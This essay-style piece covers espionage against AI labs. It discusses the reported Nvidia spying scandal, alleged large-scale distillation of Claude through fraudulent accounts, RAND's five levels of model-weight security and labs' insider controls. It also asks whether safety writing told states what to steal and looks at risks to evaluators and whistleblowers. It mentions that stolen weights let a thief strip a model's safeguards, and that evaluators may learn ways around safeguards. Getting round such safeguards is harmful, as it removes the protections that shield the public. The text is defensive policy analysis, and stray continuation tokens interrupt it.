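On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a Chinese spy plot had targeted Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. They suspected an executive linked to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, of passing information to Beijing. Huang acknowledged an extramarital affair and resigned on 12 November. China called the spying claims "entirely baseless vilification and smearing". *AI and spies* (2026), a timeline of the scandal, adds that Nvidia lost around $300 billion in market value and that officials also suspected Megaspeed of steering Nvidia's chips to China.

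Nvidia's chips are among the most sought-after products in the world, and the company is not known for warning about AI. Martin and Heijmans (2026) report in *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* that governments see the Nvidia case as part of a broad Chinese push for commercial and technological secrets. American prosecutors have also charged a Russian with stalking employees of the military contractor Palantir.

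Some copying does not require a spy inside the company. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which they could use to train their own models. Companies copy a model this way to catch up with a good product.

### How hard a model is to steal

None of these people are known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it, and could remove its safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes 38 ways an attacker might get a model's weights and sets out five levels of security, each defined by the attack it should withstand.

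| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

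RAND judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

The labs have said less about where they stand. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had more than 100 new security controls, including limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights. The controls were meant to stop criminals and most corporate spies, but not a sophisticated insider or a state that specifically targeted the company. That sounds close to RAND's third level. Google DeepMind published a framework the same year that recommends a RAND level, up to the fourth, for each dangerous ability a model might acquire, but these recommendations don't show which level the company has reached.

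By late 2026 the labs were describing their security more in terms of people and buildings than security levels. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices. Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its superintelligence laboratory in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter. These measures may work well, but outsiders cannot check, and in describing them the labs did not claim that they could withstand a determined state.

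### Did safety advocates tell states what to steal?

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* for a technological lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. A government that expects a model to bring such a lead should be willing to do almost anything to steal the model or stop a rival from having it. Critics can therefore argue that the safety field spent years explaining to governments why AI labs were the most important targets on earth.

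Aschenbrenner went further in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay urging America to stay ahead of China. He argued that the labs' unpublished training methods were, for the moment, even more important to protect than weights, and that the labs were guarding them very badly. He wanted to alarm Americans, but a foreign intelligence officer could read the same chapter as a list of priorities, much as al-Zawahiri learned from American officials which weapons they feared. This is probably the AI warning closest to Bostrom's attention hazard, because he identified a valuable secret and said it was poorly guarded.

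The reply is that money is enough to explain the interest, without any belief in superintelligence. Suppose the computing to train a model cost $300 million. A thief who wanted only to save that money could justify spending $10 million, RAND's upper limit for a routine state attack, if the chance of success was better than one in thirty.

A $1 billion operation would not make sense on that basis even if it were certain to succeed. A belief in decisive strategic advantage could lead a state to treat a model as a top priority rather than a good bargain, but so could military uses or an expectation of very large profits. But a stolen model may be out of date within a year, which makes it a worse investment.

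Aschenbrenner's essay also came too late to have caused the earliest cases. He published it in June 2024, after the break-in at OpenAI, Ding's arrest and the phishing campaign that Proofpoint found. The essay could have influenced the 2026 cases, and Bostrom's book, published ten years earlier, could have influenced any of the cases, but no public evidence suggests that either did.

A state that expected superintelligence would want Google's chip designs too, so Ding's choice of files doesn't rule out that motive in whoever might have used them. The known cases show that commercial value is enough to attract thieves. But the public hears mostly about spies who got caught, so we can't infer from these cases what the best intelligence agencies have been told to look for.

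### Safety researchers and evaluators

There is little documentation of spying on people because of their work on AI safety. No safety nonprofit or independent evaluator is known to have been a target in the cases above. Some recipients of the 2024 emails may have worked on safety, but neither Proofpoint nor OpenAI suggested that the group chose them for that reason.

That is not very reassuring, because a nonprofit with a few dozen employees is less likely than OpenAI to have a team searching its meeting rooms. An intruder could read its email for a year without anyone there noticing.

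Evaluators such as METR have also become more useful to spies as labs have trusted them with more confidential information. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning and gave it information about the model's training. Evaluators may also learn about a model's dangerous abilities, or ways around its safeguards, before the lab has fixed them. An evaluator that works for several labs may hold confidential information from all of them. Lab employees are also more likely to open an email from a tester they know than one from a stranger.

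They are poor places to look for model weights, because labs usually let evaluators use a model remotely without giving them a copy. A spy has more reason to target them for unpublished results or a way to reach someone inside a lab. The campaign Proofpoint found offers some support for this, because it targeted people in several kinds of institution who had a connection to one AI organisation.

Evaluators can do little to protect themselves from spying by avoiding publicity. The labs name them in reports on new models, and a spy would be interested in their access whether or not they had warned about extinction. Having less access could make them safer, but it would also make them worse at testing.

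### What security costs research

RAND advised labs to give fewer people access to model weights, keep fewer copies of them and watch insiders more closely. Each of these measures makes some safety research harder. Researchers who study what happens inside a model need its weights, and each outside tester is one more person who might lose a password or accept a bribe. A lab that maximized security would have very few outside testers, and the public would have to rely on the lab's own claims that its models were safe.

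Secrecy inside a lab also makes it harder for employees to check each other's work. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff on one secret project had to confirm that colleagues were on it before discussing it in shared parts of the office. A safety researcher outside such a group may not know there is anything to worry about.

Suspicion harms some researchers more than others. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 came from China, slightly more than came from the United States. Hardly any of them are spies, but employers who read about Ding or Huang may hesitate to hire Chinese applicants, and Alfozan's arrest may make them hesitate to hire Saudis. In 2022 the Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics accused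 it of bias. If labs repeat that mistake, they will lose good researchers, some of whom will go to work for the countries the labs are worried about.

Some vetting is necessary. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure its employees. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that companies would like more government help with this, but some executives complain that the help is one-sided.

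Staff who watch for spies will also notice employees who talk to journalists, regulators or safety groups. Copying a document to sell it can look the same on a security log as copying it to expose a danger. The labs could reduce this problem by giving employees a protected way to report safety concerns to someone outside the company. Without one, stricter security will make it harder for someone like Jacob Coxon to give a warning backed by evidence.

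But poor security would be worse for safety. A thief has no reason to keep a model's safeguards, and a lab that expects rivals to steal its work has less to gain from being careful. Labs would need most of these precautions even if the safety field had never existed, because Ding, at least, was after technology Google built to make money.
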